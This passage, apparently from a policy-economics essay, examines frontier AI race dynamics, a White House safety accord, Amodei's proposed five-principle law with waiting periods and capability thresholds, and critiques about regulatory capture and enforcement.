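The accord could still do some good. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, the accord would help most by improving controls at the least careful of the six. A written warning from an auditor could also help victims prove that a company had been careless.

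Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. Better safety work could even speed the race up. If the audits made safety research 50 per cent more productive and the labs kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 51 per cent. But the labs in the model respond to the lower danger by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 78 per cent, so the chance falls only to 59 per cent. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, but a law that copied them would not limit speed either.

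Audits look more useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because restraint is easier to sustain when firms quickly learn what their rivals are doing. But the accord doesn't require auditors to share their findings with rival companies. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could lead to stronger promises. Gan cites a law firm's warning that the meetings may also raise antitrust concerns.

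### Slowing down together

Two months before the accord, AI company employees had asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to help countries work together on tools for controlling how fast frontier AI advances. More than 1,300 people signed the letter, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

The employees asked for a way to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. A reliable way to detect secret training runs, for example, would let each lab slow down without fearing that its rivals were cheating. Such a method would itself be a public good, which is a good reason to ask governments to fund it.

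In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he thought that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays AI by no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent, while the 69-month rule lowers it to 6 per cent.

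In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones.
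- Outside evaluators would have much the same access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds if safety measures had not improved enough to match. Amodei did not say where the thresholds should be.

The waiting period would matter more as AI development sped up. If a new generation takes six months, a 90-day wait could lengthen the cycle by at most half. If AI could build its successor in a month, the same wait could make the cycle four times as long. The actual delay might be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

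Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop others, and it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others will follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. A free rider would not give up that much, but Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

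Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public. This weakest-link argument is why he wants the rules to be compulsory. But a US law would not bind Chinese developers. American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them, so a 12-month delay could use up the whole lead. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he thinks would give American companies time to be careful. Trump has cited the same fear of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

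Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts they would constrain a company that wanted to get around them. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another that it treats as the real one.

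### Rules that suit the companies they regulate

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which happens when companies shape rules to benefit themselves at the public's expense. They can do this by supporting rules with high fixed costs. If audits and testing cost every company $50 million a year, they would take 0.25 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 25 per cent from one that earns $200 million. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, warned that big labs with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers.

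Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so smaller ones like Argil would probably be exempt. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would similarly limit compulsory government testing to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold meant to cover only frontier models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A fixed threshold can become outdated as training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model may need fewer calculations. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, which avoid this problem, but capabilities are harder to measure.

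An exemption doesn't help a small company that is about to become a frontier lab, because its costs would jump when it crossed the threshold, just as it began to challenge the leaders. The government could reduce that jump by paying for the tests. A speed limit also favours whoever is ahead when it begins, since everyone slows down and the order stays the same. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue by the time it proposed a speed limit.

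Critics also distrust the people who would enforce the rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei's plan would rely on auditors with financial or personal ties to Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement. It goes too far in claiming that Anthropic's circle controls all of these institutions, since Amodei would also give government agencies a role. But the field is small, and researchers do move between labs and the bodies that test them. Rules that stop evaluators from holding shares in a lab, or from assessing one that recently employed them, would address much of this objection.

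A company that wanted only to keep out competitors would have little reason to make some of Amodei's proposals. He wants Anthropic to remain open to lawsuits, and he would let states pass stricter laws than the federal government's.

Companies can also weaken proposed rules. A draft presidential order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. After the industry and Sacks objected, the final version allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

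### Which remedy fits which problem

| Remedy | Research that rivals can use for free | Harm to outsiders | The race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Little effect | Helps, up to what the company can pay | Makes haste slightly more expensive |
| Compulsory insurance | Helps if one insurer covers most labs | Helps, up to the policy's limit | Makes haste slightly more expensive |
| Joint research | Helps | Helps only if labs use the results | No direct effect |
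| Public subsidies | Help if labs have to publish | Help only if labs use the results | No direct effect |
| Compulsory safety spending | Helps if it covers shared research | Helps somewhat | Does not slow it |
| White House accord | Little effect | Helps if companies act on the audits | Does not slow it |
| Waiting periods and capability thresholds | Indirect help | Help by reducing the danger | Slow it for every lab they bind |

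Amodei's plan deals with harm to outsiders and the race, but none of its five principles includes funding for shared research. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days might help indirectly, since a lab could use its newest model for safety work during that time but not to build a successor. The lab could still keep its findings to itself, so Congress would need to fund published research separately.
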